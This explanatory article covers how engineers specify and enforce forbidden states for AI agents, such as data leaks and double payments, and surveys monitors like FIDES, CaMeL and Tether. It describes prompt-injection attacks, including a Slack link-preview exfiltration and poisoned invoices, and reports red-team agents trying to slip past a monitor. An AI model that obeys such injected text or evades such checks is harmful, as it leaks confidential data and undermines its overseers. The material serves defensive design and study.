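# Specifying dangerous states for AI agents: how forbidden outcomes such as data exfiltration and double payment are defined, enforced and checked

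## What is a dangerous state, and what does it mean to reach one?

Specifying dangerous states means writing down, in a form that software can check, the situations that an AI agent must never bring about. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through other software, such as by sending email, moving money or editing records. Some results are unacceptable even if they happen rarely, such as a supplier's bank details in a stranger's mailbox or two payments for one bill. Engineers describe these results as a set of states, then try to keep the agent out of that set while it runs or prove beforehand that it cannot get in. The vocabulary comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that programs running side by side would never spoil each other's work.

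An AI agent runs in a loop. The model receives its instructions and everything that has happened so far as text. It responds with either a final message, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a piece of outside software and the arguments for it. The program around the model executes the request, appends the result to the text, and gives the model another turn. The model itself only produces text, so a payment happens only when the program passes the request to the bank, and a check can block the request before then.

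Take an accounts assistant built this way. It has five tools:

- *read inbox* returns new mail, including invoices;
- *look up supplier* returns a supplier's confidential record, with bank details and negotiated prices;
- *pay* settles an invoice;
- *check payment status* returns whether a payment has gone through;
- *send email* sends any text to any address.

Let E be the set of states in which confidential data has reached an unapproved recipient, and D the set in which an invoice has been settled twice. The assistant must never reach a state in either set. It can do so without bad intent, by misreading an address and leaking data, or by retrying a payment after a slow bank response and paying twice. Outsiders can also cause either outcome through prompt injection, because anyone can email the assistant an invoice containing instructions that the model then follows.

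### States, steps and the forbidden set

A state is the values, at one moment, of all the facts that the specification tracks about the agent and its surroundings. The specifier leaves out nearly everything else about the real situation, such as the weather and the font of the invoice, and this reduction is called an abstraction. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a system that predicts when an agent is heading toward a dangerous state, builds its abstraction from yes-or-no questions. With n questions, each real situation becomes a string of n answers, so there are at most 2ⁿ states.

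A transition is one step from a state to the next. Usually a tool call causes it, though the world can also move by itself, as when a bank completes a transfer overnight. A trace is the sequence of tool calls and results in one run. A state is reachable if some sequence of possible transitions leads to it from the start. The forbidden set, F, is the set of dangerous states, and for the accounts assistant it is everything in E or D. Specifiers almost never list its members one by one. They give a condition, and a state belongs to F if it meets the condition. The basic requirement then fits on one line:

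Reach(s₀) ∩ F = ∅

The requirement is that no state reachable from the starting state s₀ is in the forbidden set. Wang and colleagues write this in temporal logic as AG ¬*unsafe*, where A means "along all paths" and G means "at every point".

In this formula, F describes what people refuse to accept, and it would stay the same if they swapped the model for another. Reach depends on the system's tools, its permissions, and any checks between the model and the tools. An agent can therefore be unsafe even if F is specified correctly, and a proof that gets Reach right can still be useless if F omits a disaster that matters.

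A language model's next move depends on the whole conversation and partly on chance. The transition rules define which states can follow which, and they usually cover every call the model might propose instead of predicting one. A result proved this way holds whichever call the model chooses, even if an attacker controls that choice through a poisoned invoice. The analysis is pessimistic, though, because it counts paths that the model might never take.

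### A model with twelve states

A simple example has three variables. *Holds* is yes once the agent has confidential data in its text, *leaked* is yes once such data has reached an unapproved recipient, and *settlements* is the number of times a particular invoice has been paid, recorded as 0, 1, or 2 or more. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, and the run starts in (no, no, 0).

Looking up a supplier sets *holds* to yes. We assume for now that every payment call settles the invoice immediately, so paying raises *settlements* by one. Sending an email sets *leaked* to yes if *holds* is yes, the text contains the data and the recipient is unapproved. Reading the inbox and checking a payment don't change any of the three variables.

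| holds / leaked | 0 settlements | 1 settlement | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| no / no | permitted (start) | permitted | forbidden (D) |
| yes / no | permitted | permitted | forbidden (D) |
| yes / yes | forbidden (E) | forbidden (E) | forbidden (E and D) |
| no / yes | forbidden (E), unreachable | forbidden (E), unreachable | forbidden (E and D), unreachable |

Eight of the twelve states are forbidden. The assistant cannot reach three of them, because it cannot leak data it never held. It can reach the other five in a few steps. For example, a lookup followed by one careless email leads into E, and two payments lead into D. The assistant therefore fails the requirement as it stands. To fix this, somebody has to remove transitions, for example by refusing a payment once *settlements* is 1. With the right refusals in place, the assistant can reach only the four permitted states.

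A proof can show that a state is unreachable without trying every run. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) uses the example of two programs that share a buffer with room for b messages. One program adds messages and the other removes them, and the goal is to prove that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b. The programs can interleave in too many ways to test exhaustively, so the proof covers single steps instead of whole runs. It attaches conditions to the points in each program, then shows that the initial state satisfies them and that every possible step from a state that satisfies them leads to another that does. By induction, no run of any length can violate them.

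The same argument rules out the bottom row of the table. The condition is "if *leaked* is yes, then *holds* is yes". It is true at the start, where both are no. An email can set *leaked* to yes only when *holds* is already yes, and no step ever turns *holds* back to no. That last point is an assumption about the software, and it can fail. If the company wipes the assistant's text between invoices, *holds* goes back to no while *leaked* stays yes, and the three impossible states become possible. F already includes those states, so the specification doesn't need to change.

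### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

A requirement that the system never enters F is a safety property, in a technical sense narrower than the everyday one. Lamport introduced the term for a statement that something will not happen, and paired it with the liveness property, a statement that something must happen. Owicki and Lamport (1982) described safety as the program never entering an unacceptable state, and liveness as the program eventually entering a desirable one. For the accounts assistant, "no invoice has two settlements" is a safety property and "every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) make the same distinction for a financial planner made of several agents in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. One safety property is that no investment goes ahead before another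 agent has calculated the risk, and one liveness property is that the user's request eventually gets a response.

The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops simply repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can bring it back into P:

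σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σ[..i]β ∉ P

Here σ is the run, σ[..i] is its first i states, and β is any continuation. The beginning σ[..i] is called a bad prefix. In the trace *read inbox*, *pay*, *pay*, where both payments are for the same invoice, the run is still fine after the first payment, and the bad prefix ends at the second.

Unlike a safety property, a liveness property can't be refuted by any finite trace, because some continuation would still satisfy it. If the assistant has ignored an invoice for three weeks, it might still pay tomorrow. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an example that is easy to mistake for a safety rule: "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". A payment without a confirmation doesn't violate this rule as long as the run can go on, because the confirmation can still come. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property.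 For "a confirmation follows within an hour", a trace becomes a bad prefix when the hour ends without a confirmation.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the assistant pays each valid invoice exactly once" combines the safety property "it never pays a valid invoice twice" with the liveness property "it pays each valid invoice at some point". The split matters in practice because an assistant that does nothing satisfies the safety property, along with every other requirement to stay out of F, provided that the starting state is outside F and the world does not enter F on its own.

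After a bad prefix, "no continuation can bring it back" means that the run can no longer satisfy the requirement, which says *never*. The damage itself may still be reversible. Suppose the supplier refunds the second payment. If *settlements* counts payments ever made, the agent remains in D. If the specifier had tracked the current balance instead, the refund would take the system out of the forbidden set, but the run would still have violated "never enter it". Both specifications are legitimate, and the company's choice depends on whether it regards a refunded double payment as a near miss or as a failure.

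### Rules about the past

Many important rules concern the order of events, and it is not obvious how to express them as sets of states. Suppose the assistant has a sixth tool that cancels a scheduled payment, and a rule that it must never cancel before checking the payment's status. If the specification tracks only whether the payment is cancelled, the state right after the cancellation is the same whether or not a check came first, so no choice of forbidden states can separate a run that follows the rule from one that breaks it.

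The remedy is to add a memory variable, *checked*, which starts at no and becomes yes when the agent checks the status. Cancelling without a check now leads to the state (*checked* = no, *cancelled* = yes), so the rule becomes a forbidden set containing only that state. But if the agent cancels first and checks afterwards, the run ends in (yes, yes), the same state as a run that follows the rule, so inspecting only the final state would miss the violation. Catching it requires either inspecting every state in the run or adding another variable that becomes yes at the first violation and stays yes.

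Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, notes that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, a condition that is true in every state of every run. Many rules are about histories, but we can still speak of forbidden *states* because these variables can record the relevant history in the current state. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, instead put the memory into a separate automaton, a small machine that reads the run state by state and changes its own state as it goes. A run violates the safety property when the automaton has no next move for an input.

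Policies differ in how much memory they need. Ray describes an email and payments assistant, much like the accounts assistant, under three policies. "After the user revokes access, send nothing further" needs one yes-or-no variable. A cap on the total transferred to each recipient per day needs a running sum for every recipient and every day. The third policy forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list, and it is difficult because someone or something has to judge whether a given text contains personal data, not because of memory. The state often has to track time as well. A household robot in Wang and colleagues may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the state has to include the minutes since it left.

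### Why the state decides, and not the action

The same action can be harmless or disastrous, so forbidding actions, though simpler, is not enough. The assistant's first and second payments of an invoice can be identical calls, with the same tool, invoice number and amount. Banning the call would stop the assistant from doing its job, but permitting it would allow the double payment. The two calls differ in the state in which they are made, and therefore in the state they lead to. Emailing a supplier's bank details to the company's own treasurer is routine, but emailing them to an unapproved address is a leak. Likewise, the robot may leave the kitchen as long as the stove is off.

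The model's wording is an even weaker guide to whether it has reached a dangerous state. If the model writes that it will forward the bank details but then makes no tool call, the details haven't left the conversation, though revealing them there is itself a leak if the other party is a stranger. A polite, correct-sounding message can also accompany the tool call that does the damage.

Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, measured how far the two differ. They wrote 600 synthetic attack cases, a hundred in each of six families, including instructions hidden in documents, instructions hidden in tool results, and attempts to plant false rules in the agent's long-term memory. They ran five models on every case under four versions of the system prompt, one with no added protection and three with protective instructions. They kept three separate scores.

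The semantic score comes from a second language model, which reads the agent's answer and judges whether the agent went along with the attack. The audit score is based only on the answers that failed this test, and measures whether they contain evidence of harm, such as an exact secret string or a commitment to an unsafe action. For the sandbox score, the researchers reran the cases with working tools connected to isolated stores of files, email, memory and databases, then used fixed rules to compare the contents of the stores before and after. Only the sandbox score tests whether the agent actually reached a forbidden state.

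Without added protection, the models went along with the attack in 840 of 3,000 answers, or 28.0 percent. Of these answers, 504 contained evidence of harm and 336 did not. The share with evidence varied greatly by type of attack. It was 251 of 272 among answers that accepted a false memory, mostly because the model wrote or endorsed the planted rule in the answer itself, but only 15 of 80 for instructions hidden in documents. In the sandbox, harm occurred in 124 of 3,000 runs, or 4.1 percent. The models also ranked differently in the sandbox than in their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on both the semantic and the sandbox score and Kimi K2.5 the highest, but Qwen3.6-Plus was second worst in its answers (35.5 percent) and second best in the sandbox (1.7 percent).

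Across all four prompts, 347 of 12,000 sandbox runs ended in harm, and in 291 of those the same model had passed the semantic test on the same case. As Tian and colleagues stress, the answer and the sandbox run were separate model calls with different prompts and tools. The judge never saw the harmful runs, so the result does not measure how many harms a judge would miss when reading an agent's actual transcript. The 291 passes are 84 percent of the harmful runs, close to what two unrelated measurements would give, since about 85 percent of all answers passed. Sandbox harm followed 3.05 percent of the failed answers and 2.86 percent of the passed ones. In this pooled data, a model's answer in words was almost no guide to what it did when it had tools, which is a reason to measure both.

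Comparing attempts and harm inside the sandbox avoids the problem, because both numbers come from the same set of runs. Without added protection, the models attempted a tool call associated with the attack in 13.4 percent of runs on average, and the stores ended up in a harmful state in 4.1 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 12.5 and 2.2 percent. Counting every attempt as harm would have made the average harm rate about three times too high. Attempts are still useful to record, because a call that failed in one sandbox might succeed against a real mail server.

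## How is data exfiltration written as a forbidden state?

Data exfiltration is the movement of data to someone who should not have it. The twelve-state model represented this with a single variable, *leaked*. To set that variable, software needs criteria for which data is confidential, who is approved to receive it, and whether a given text contains it. The rule "never email confidential data" does not provide these criteria.

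Suppose the assistant reads in a supplier's record that the company pays €44 per unit. The sentence "we pay 12 percent less than last year" doesn't contain that number, but a competitor who knows last year's price was €50 can work it out. The assistant could also translate the record, encode it, or save it under another name and send the file next week. A filter that searches outgoing mail for the original text would miss all of these disclosures. Approval is just as hard to define, since a supplier may see its own bank details but not those of its rivals. Data can also leave by routes other than email, such as the reference line on a payment, which the payee can read.

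### A leak with the right recipient

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) describes a leak in which the agent writes only to its own user. The user asks the agent to summarize a spreadsheet of customer feedback and send the most negative comments over Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker has submitted feedback that tells the agent to add a link whose web address contains an encoded copy of the spreadsheet. The agent sends the message to the user as requested. Slack then automatically opens the link to show a preview, and this request carries the data to the attacker's server. The researchers reproduced the leak in two widely used agent systems, whose providers then fixed it. An outlet therefore includes every person and program that receives data as a result of the call, not only the recipient named in the address field.

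The proposed remedy was an analyzer that checks the trace against a list of rules before each tool call. The rule for this case raises an error if the agent has read a Google document or spreadsheet and then tries to send a Slack message with link previews on. The rule language has an operator for information flow, but the operator tests only whether one event came before another. The rule therefore stops every message with previews once the agent has read a document, even if the message contains nothing from it.

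The equivalent for the accounts assistant is "no outside email after a supplier lookup". This rule would prevent leaks by email, but it would also prevent the assistant from telling a supplier that its payment is on the way. To block leaks but allow this kind of email, the specification has to track where the data went after the lookup.

### Labels and the set E

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, specifies which data movements are forbidden by labeling each piece of data and updating the labels as software copies or combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents in a system called FIDES. The simplest scheme has two labels, public and confidential, with confidential ranked higher. Data may move only to a place with an equal or higher label. When software combines two pieces of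 data, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as high as both, called the join and written ⊔. For example, the join of public and confidential is confidential.

Two labels cannot express that a supplier may see its own record and no other. For this, Costa and colleagues use the set of people allowed to read the data as its label. A smaller set is a higher label, and the join of two labels is their intersection, because only someone allowed to read both inputs may read the combination:

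readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Each outlet has a set R of everyone who will see what goes through it. The monitor allows the assistant to send x through it only if R ⊆ readers(x). With two suppliers, A and B, this rule gives the following results.

| Data | Allowed readers | Email to supplier A | Email to the treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's record | treasurer, clerk, A | allowed | allowed |
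| B's record | treasurer, clerk, B | blocked | allowed |
| price comparison made from both | treasurer, clerk | blocked | allowed |

Set E can now be given by a condition. Let the state record every delivery as a pair (x, R), the data and the people who received it. Then:

E = { s : some delivery (x, R) in s has R ⊄ readers(x) }

The specifier must then label the data returned by every source, such as *look up supplier*, and define R correctly for every outlet. For a Slack message with previews, R includes the owner of any linked server. A person or a program must still decide which data is confidential, and that judgment can be wrong.

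The list of recipients will also have gaps. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) sorts recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown, and adds a check when sensitive records are bound for an unknown recipient. The check returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation might reveal something about the records.

Labels as described so far can only rise, but businesses often release confidential information on purpose. The company may want to tell supplier A that a rival offered a lower price without naming the rival or the price. Deliberately lowering a label is called declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that conservative restrictions can stop agents from completing tasks that legitimately require releasing selected sensitive data, and suggests having a human authorize such releases. FIDES offers an automatic method. It adds a value's type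 to its label, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. The answer to "Is B cheaper than A?" reveals at most one bit of B's record. But twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one number among a million, so a specifier who relies on this method should also have the state count the answers already released.

### What happens to labels inside a language model

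In ordinary software, a monitor can follow each value from input to output. But a language model mixes everything in its context (the text it receives) to produce each word. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls precise label tracking through a model an open challenge, and describes only one option for now, which is to assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. In practice, the whole conversation gets a single context label. Once the accounts assistant has looked up B's record, everything it writes counts as derived from that record, even an email telling supplier A "your payment is on the way". The monitor blocks that harmless email because A may not read B's record. The assistant can still email B, but once it has looked up both records, it can write to neither supplier.

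FIDES avoids this by keeping sensitive results out of the conversation. When a tool returns data with a higher label than the context, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use that name in a request to send the data to the treasurer. The program then fills in the data, checks that its label allows the recipient, and leaves the context label unchanged. If the model needs information from the data, it can query a second, quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.

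Costa and colleagues also label data as trusted or untrusted, because untrusted text may contain injected instructions. One policy permits consequential tool calls only when no untrusted data has influenced them. The other is the rule on readers above, which doesn't prevent an injection from choosing the tool call but limits the damage by blocking calls that would send data to anyone outside the allowed readers. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with prompt injections, FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES. Hiding data in variables mainly reduced the number of tasks lost to enforcement. With GPT-4o as the model and policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same kind of label tracking.

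CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps all untrusted data away from the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built on top of CaMeL, describes the design. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan fixes the control flow, meaning which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. A quarantined model without tools extracts values from documents, and an interpreter executes the plan. If the user asks the accounts assistant to pay today's invoices and email the treasurer a summary, the privileged model writes the plan before any model opens an invoice, so an instruction in an invoice to email the supplier records elsewhere can't add a step to the plan.

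An injected instruction can still corrupt a value. Suppose the plan emails a price list to the address printed on an invoice, and the quarantined model returns an attacker's address. The plan runs as written, and the price list goes to the attacker. CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and permitted readers, and a policy function checks them before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable.

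This design works poorly for some jobs. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the plan for "complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" depends on what the list contains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that using Python is another drawback, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make plans hard to analyze in advance and rule out strong guarantees about information flow.

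### Tether: labels on files and commands

FIDES and CaMeL rely on knowing what each tool does. That is reasonable for a tool like *send email*, but not for a terminal, where a single command can run a script that reads a dozen files and contacts a server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use a terminal. The monitor runs each command in isolation, works out what it did, and applies its effects only if the policy permits them.

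Tether's state has three parts, written ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the context label, the label of everything the agent has seen so far. P is the privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator. σ maps each resource, such as a file or a network address, to its labels. (A file can have separate labels for its content and for attributes such as its location, which matter less here.) Tether reduces every command to a sequence of eleven abstract actions, each with a fixed rule for updating the state. The main ones work like this for file contents:

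| Action | Context label T | File label σ |
|---|---|---|
| read file r | becomes T ⊔ σ(r) | unchanged |
| write to file r | unchanged | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| copy file s to file d | unchanged | σ(d) becomes σ(s), joined with the label of d's folder |
| combine several files into d | unchanged | σ(d) becomes the join of their labels, joined with the label of d's folder |
| delete file r | unchanged | σ(r) drops to the lowest label |
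| send from context, or upload a file | unchanged | unchanged |

Reading raises the context label because the data enters the agent's conversation. Writing raises the file's label because the agent may be writing down something it read. Copying moves data between files without the agent seeing it, so only the destination's label changes. Sending and uploading don't change the state, and the policy has to check the labels before allowing them.

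The paper's main example has three commands. A company keeps its inventory in a sensitive file, and the agent may upload a public status report to an outside site. The agent first uploads the report, which Tether allows because the report's label is public. The agent then copies the inventory over the report, which Tether also allows because the data stays on the machine. The report's label is now sensitive, so when the agent repeats the exact same upload command, Tether denies it. The policy needs only one rule for this, that an uploaded file must be public.

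A rule over a log of past events can catch the same leak, but it has to describe the route the data took. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, a rule written for a single copy won't match. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with m kinds of copying action, a chain of j copies can take mʲ forms, each needing its own pattern. A rule against uploading anything written after the inventory was read covers every chain, but it also blocks a file copied from a public template. Labels avoid both problems because each copy passes its label to the next.

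Tether's context label, T, is still coarse. If the agent displays the inventory on screen instead of copying it, T becomes sensitive. The fuller version of the example policy checks T together with the file's label, so the agent can then no longer upload even a public file to an outside site. None of the eleven actions lowers T. Sistla and colleagues left out declassification because their policy didn't need it, and they say it would be easy to add.

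#### Finding out what a command does

Tether runs each command against a disposable layer over the file system, so the command's changes don't affect the real files. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a network. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests until the policy allows them. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes to the real system. Otherwise, it discards them.

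System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it computed its output. If a script reads file *a* and then writes file *b*, Tether treats data as having moved from *a* to *b*, even if the script wrote only the date. This errs on the side of blocking. A search through every file on the machine counts as reading all of them, including secret files, even if the agent looks only at the few matching lines.

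#### Proofs about the policy

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved some general facts about it, for example that adding a permissive rule can never override an existing denial, and that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. They also proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. One, concerning exfiltration, is that in any run the policy allows, secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.

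These proofs use the same kind of step-by-step induction that Lamport used for the shared buffer, so they cover runs of any length. A language model drafts each proof, but Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false theorem. When an invariant doesn't hold, the model searches for a counterexample, a sequence of allowed actions that ends in a bad state.

The Lean proof covers only the abstract actions. If Tether misreads a system call and misses a copy, data can leave even though the theorem still holds. To find such gaps, the researchers generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen mechanism, and compared Tether's inferences with the known answer. They also instructed an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether, as they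 fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links (second names for the same file).

#### Results and what they leave out

Tether's main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent pursued only an ordinary task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs that were in scope, 199 from the first benchmark and 145 from the second. It also blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3 percent) on MonitoringBenchHonest and 69 of 1,372 (5.0 percent) on LinuxArena.

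Of these 74 false blocks, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, 7 from contact with undeclared servers, and 17 from reads of secret or sensitive files, as in the search example. Sistla and colleagues regard the first two groups as reasonable denials. They refined the policy by testing candidate versions on benchmark traces, so the false-block rate on unfamiliar work could be higher.

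On the same cases, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, caught 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and falsely blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy supplied as text, its false blocks fell to 3.5 percent, below Tether's overall 4.7 percent, but it caught only 89.2 percent of the attacks.

The perfect score covers only runs that were "in scope", meaning that every action took place in the foreground and Tether could capture and model it. The researchers found that 28.2 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 percent of LinuxArena runs required a judgment about content that no rule about labels can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. Other runs used background processes or databases, whose internal data flows Tether doesn't model. A stricter policy that forbids both would let Tether intercept a further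 36.3 and 71.5 percent of runs, respectively, but only by stopping the agent or asking the user whenever the agent accesses a database, whatever the query does. This would seriously restrict the accounts assistant, which gets its supplier records from a database.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

Labels follow data that moves from one place to another, but a secret can also escape through a decision, which is called an implicit flow. Suppose the assistant's plan contains the step "if B's price is above €40, email supplier A the words 'received, thank you'", and the monitor checks only the labels on what goes out. The monitor allows the email because its text is a fixed public phrase. But if A knows about the condition, A learns something about B's price from whether the email arrives.

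No set of forbidden states for a single run can catch this leak. If the price is €45 and the email goes out, the trace could be the same as that of an assistant that thanks A regardless of the price, which leaks nothing. Whether there is a leak depends on how this run differs from the one that would have happened at €35.

The requirement that rules it out is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Secret inputs must make no difference to what a public observer sees. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write it as a condition on the set T of all the system's traces (T here is not Tether's context label). Leaving aside a technical condition on the type of system, it reads:

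for every t in T there is a t′ in T such that t′ has no secret inputs and public(t′) = public(t)

Here public(t) is the sequence of inputs and outputs that the public observer sees in t. Alpern and Schneider defined a property as a set of acceptable traces. This requirement isn't a property in that sense, because whether t is acceptable depends on whether the system can also produce t′. Clarkson and Schneider call it a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies the requirement if its full set of traces is one of those sets.

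An analyst can turn some hyperproperties back into forbidden states by changing what counts as a state. One relative of noninterference requires that two runs which look the same to the public observer at the start continue to look the same. Two finite traces are enough to refute it, so an analyst can model two copies of the system running side by side, treat each pair of states as one state, and forbid the pairs in which the public views have diverged. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this works, with k copies, for every safety hyperproperty that a fixed number k of finite traces can refute. Each added copy multiplies the number of states, so two copies of the twelve-state model have 144 pairs.

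This is harder for language models because they sample words at random. Two runs with identical inputs can differ, and the paired check would count this as a leak. Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model in their proofs. Some versions of noninterference tolerate randomness, but a monitor works by removing runs, and under these versions that can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen without any pattern. Any output is possible whatever the secret is, so in this sense the output reveals nothing. If the first two options are removed, the system always outputs the secret. By contrast, removing runs can never make a system violate a safety property.

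FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than full noninterference. It covers the direct movement of data, but not what an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes or from the timing and size of network messages. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid every publicly visible call after any read of secret data. Such a ban is close to the Invariant Labs rule and to an example in Clarkson and Schneider, "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file", which is an ordinary safety property. A specifier can therefore close most implicit flows with a set of forbidden states, but this would stop most useful work. Set E instead lets the assistant keep writing to suppliers and leaves implicit flows open. This seems the better choice for the accounts assistant, since an attacker who wants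 bank details would have to extract them a few bits at a time, but it would be a poor choice for a secret that is itself a yes or a no.

### Relabeling as a way around the definition

Another weakness of the condition for E is that it compares each delivery with readers(x) without specifying when to read the labels, which can change. If a tool marks B's record as public just before the assistant emails it to A, then R ⊆ readers(x) holds and the state is outside E.

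In the 1980s, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory raised this problem against the Bell-LaPadula model, the most influential security model of the time. Bell and LaPadula had developed it for military computers in the 1970s. In their model, a state is secure if, roughly, no user can read a file classified above the user's clearance or write to a file classified below it. Under their "Basic Security Theorem", a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if every step preserves these conditions.

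McLean answered with an invented system called System Z. According to Open Measure's *System Z (Dictionary Entry)*, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest level when any user asks for access to any file. Everyone can then read everything, yet every state satisfies the definition because no file is above any user's level. McLean concludes in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the theorem lends the model no support, since one can prove it for models that are obviously not secure.

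Forbidding all label changes would fix this, but it would also block deliberate releases and harmless reductions. For example, Tether lowers a file's label when the agent deletes the file or copies a public one over it, because the sensitive content is gone. A better repair is to base the definition on the labels that data had at its source, as Sistla and colleagues do in their theorem on exfiltration. The theorem uses the labels at the start of the run and follows where the data went regardless of current labels, so lowering a label along the way would not help a leak pass.

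For the accounts assistant, let readers₀(o) be the people allowed to read source o when the data first entered the system. A delivery (x, R) puts the state in E if some source o of x has R ⊄ readers₀(o) and nobody with the authority to release that data to R has done so. The state needs a record of such releases, and the specification must define who can add to it. The assistant can share the fact that a rival is cheaper if the treasurer approves the release through a separate program. But if the assistant can write the approval itself, a poisoned invoice can cause it to do so, and forbidding E gives no more protection than System Z does.

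## How is double payment written as a forbidden state?

Double payment looks easier to define than a leak because the bank's ledger records amounts as numbers, and nobody has to judge what a text reveals. The twelve-state model used a counter, *settlements*, for the payments made on each invoice, and put a state in D once the counter reached 2. This rule gives wrong results in ordinary bookkeeping because the company wants to avoid paying more than it owes, and the number of payments doesn't measure that.

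### Testing "two settlements of one invoice"

Take a supplier that charges €900 for a delivery, and let the invoice number identify the invoice. Four cases test the definition.

| Case | Settlements per invoice number | In D by this definition? | Should it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays one invoice in three agreed instalments of €300 | 3 | yes | no |
| The company pays, the supplier refunds the money, and the company pays again | 2 | yes | no |
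| The supplier sends two invoices of €900 for two deliveries, and the company pays both | 1 and 1 | no | no |
| The supplier sends one invoice twice, as 881 and as R-881, and the company pays both | 1 and 1 | no | yes |

The definition is wrong in three of the four cases. It forbids two normal practices and permits the one case in which the company loses €900. Comparing the supplier and the amount instead of the invoice number would catch R-881, but it would also treat the two genuine deliveries as one, so the supplier would never get paid for the second.

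What the company must not pay twice is the debt behind the invoice. Call this debt an obligation. Several documents can describe the same obligation, and several payments can settle it. D then becomes a condition on totals:

D = { s : some obligation o in s has paid(o) − refunded(o) > owed(o) }

This gives the right answer in all four cases, as long as the specification treats 881 and R-881 as the same obligation. In the refund case, the balance rises to €900, falls to zero and rises to €900 again, so it never exceeds the debt. A real double payment still counts as a violation even if it is later refunded, because the balance has already been above €900.

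When the company pays in instalments, the formula can detect a double payment months late. If the assistant sends the first €300 twice, the total is €600, which is less than the €900 owed for the delivery, so the state enters D only with the fourth payment. The specifier should therefore treat each instalment as its own obligation. The state can also enter D without any action by the assistant. If the supplier issues a €50 credit note after the company has paid in full, *owed* drops to €850, which is less than the company has paid. To avoid this, *owed* can mean the amount owed when the payment went out.

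The hardest part is deciding which documents belong to the same obligation. Nothing on invoice R-881 has to mention 881. A person would compare both with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, and software can do the same if the company keeps those records. Both kinds of mistake cost something: splitting one obligation into two lets a double payment through, and merging two leaves a supplier unpaid. It also matters who can create an obligation. If the assistant adds one whenever it reads a new invoice number, anyone who resends an invoice under a new number raises the amount owed, and the second payment no longer counts as double. As with releases of confidential data, that record has to come from a source that the sender of an email can't write to. (A first payment that nobody authorised is a different danger, which needs its own forbidden set.)

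### How one payment becomes two

In the twelve-state model, every payment call settles the invoice immediately, and the agent knows that it has. In practice, the call crosses a network, and the response can get lost on the way back.

| Step | Paid, according to the bank | What the agent has seen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls *pay* for €900 | €0 | nothing yet |
| The bank transfers the money | €900 | nothing yet |
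| The connection drops before the confirmation arrives | €900 | a timeout error |
| The agent calls *pay* again | €900 | a timeout error |
| The bank treats the call as a new order and confirms it | €1,800 | a timeout error, then a confirmation |

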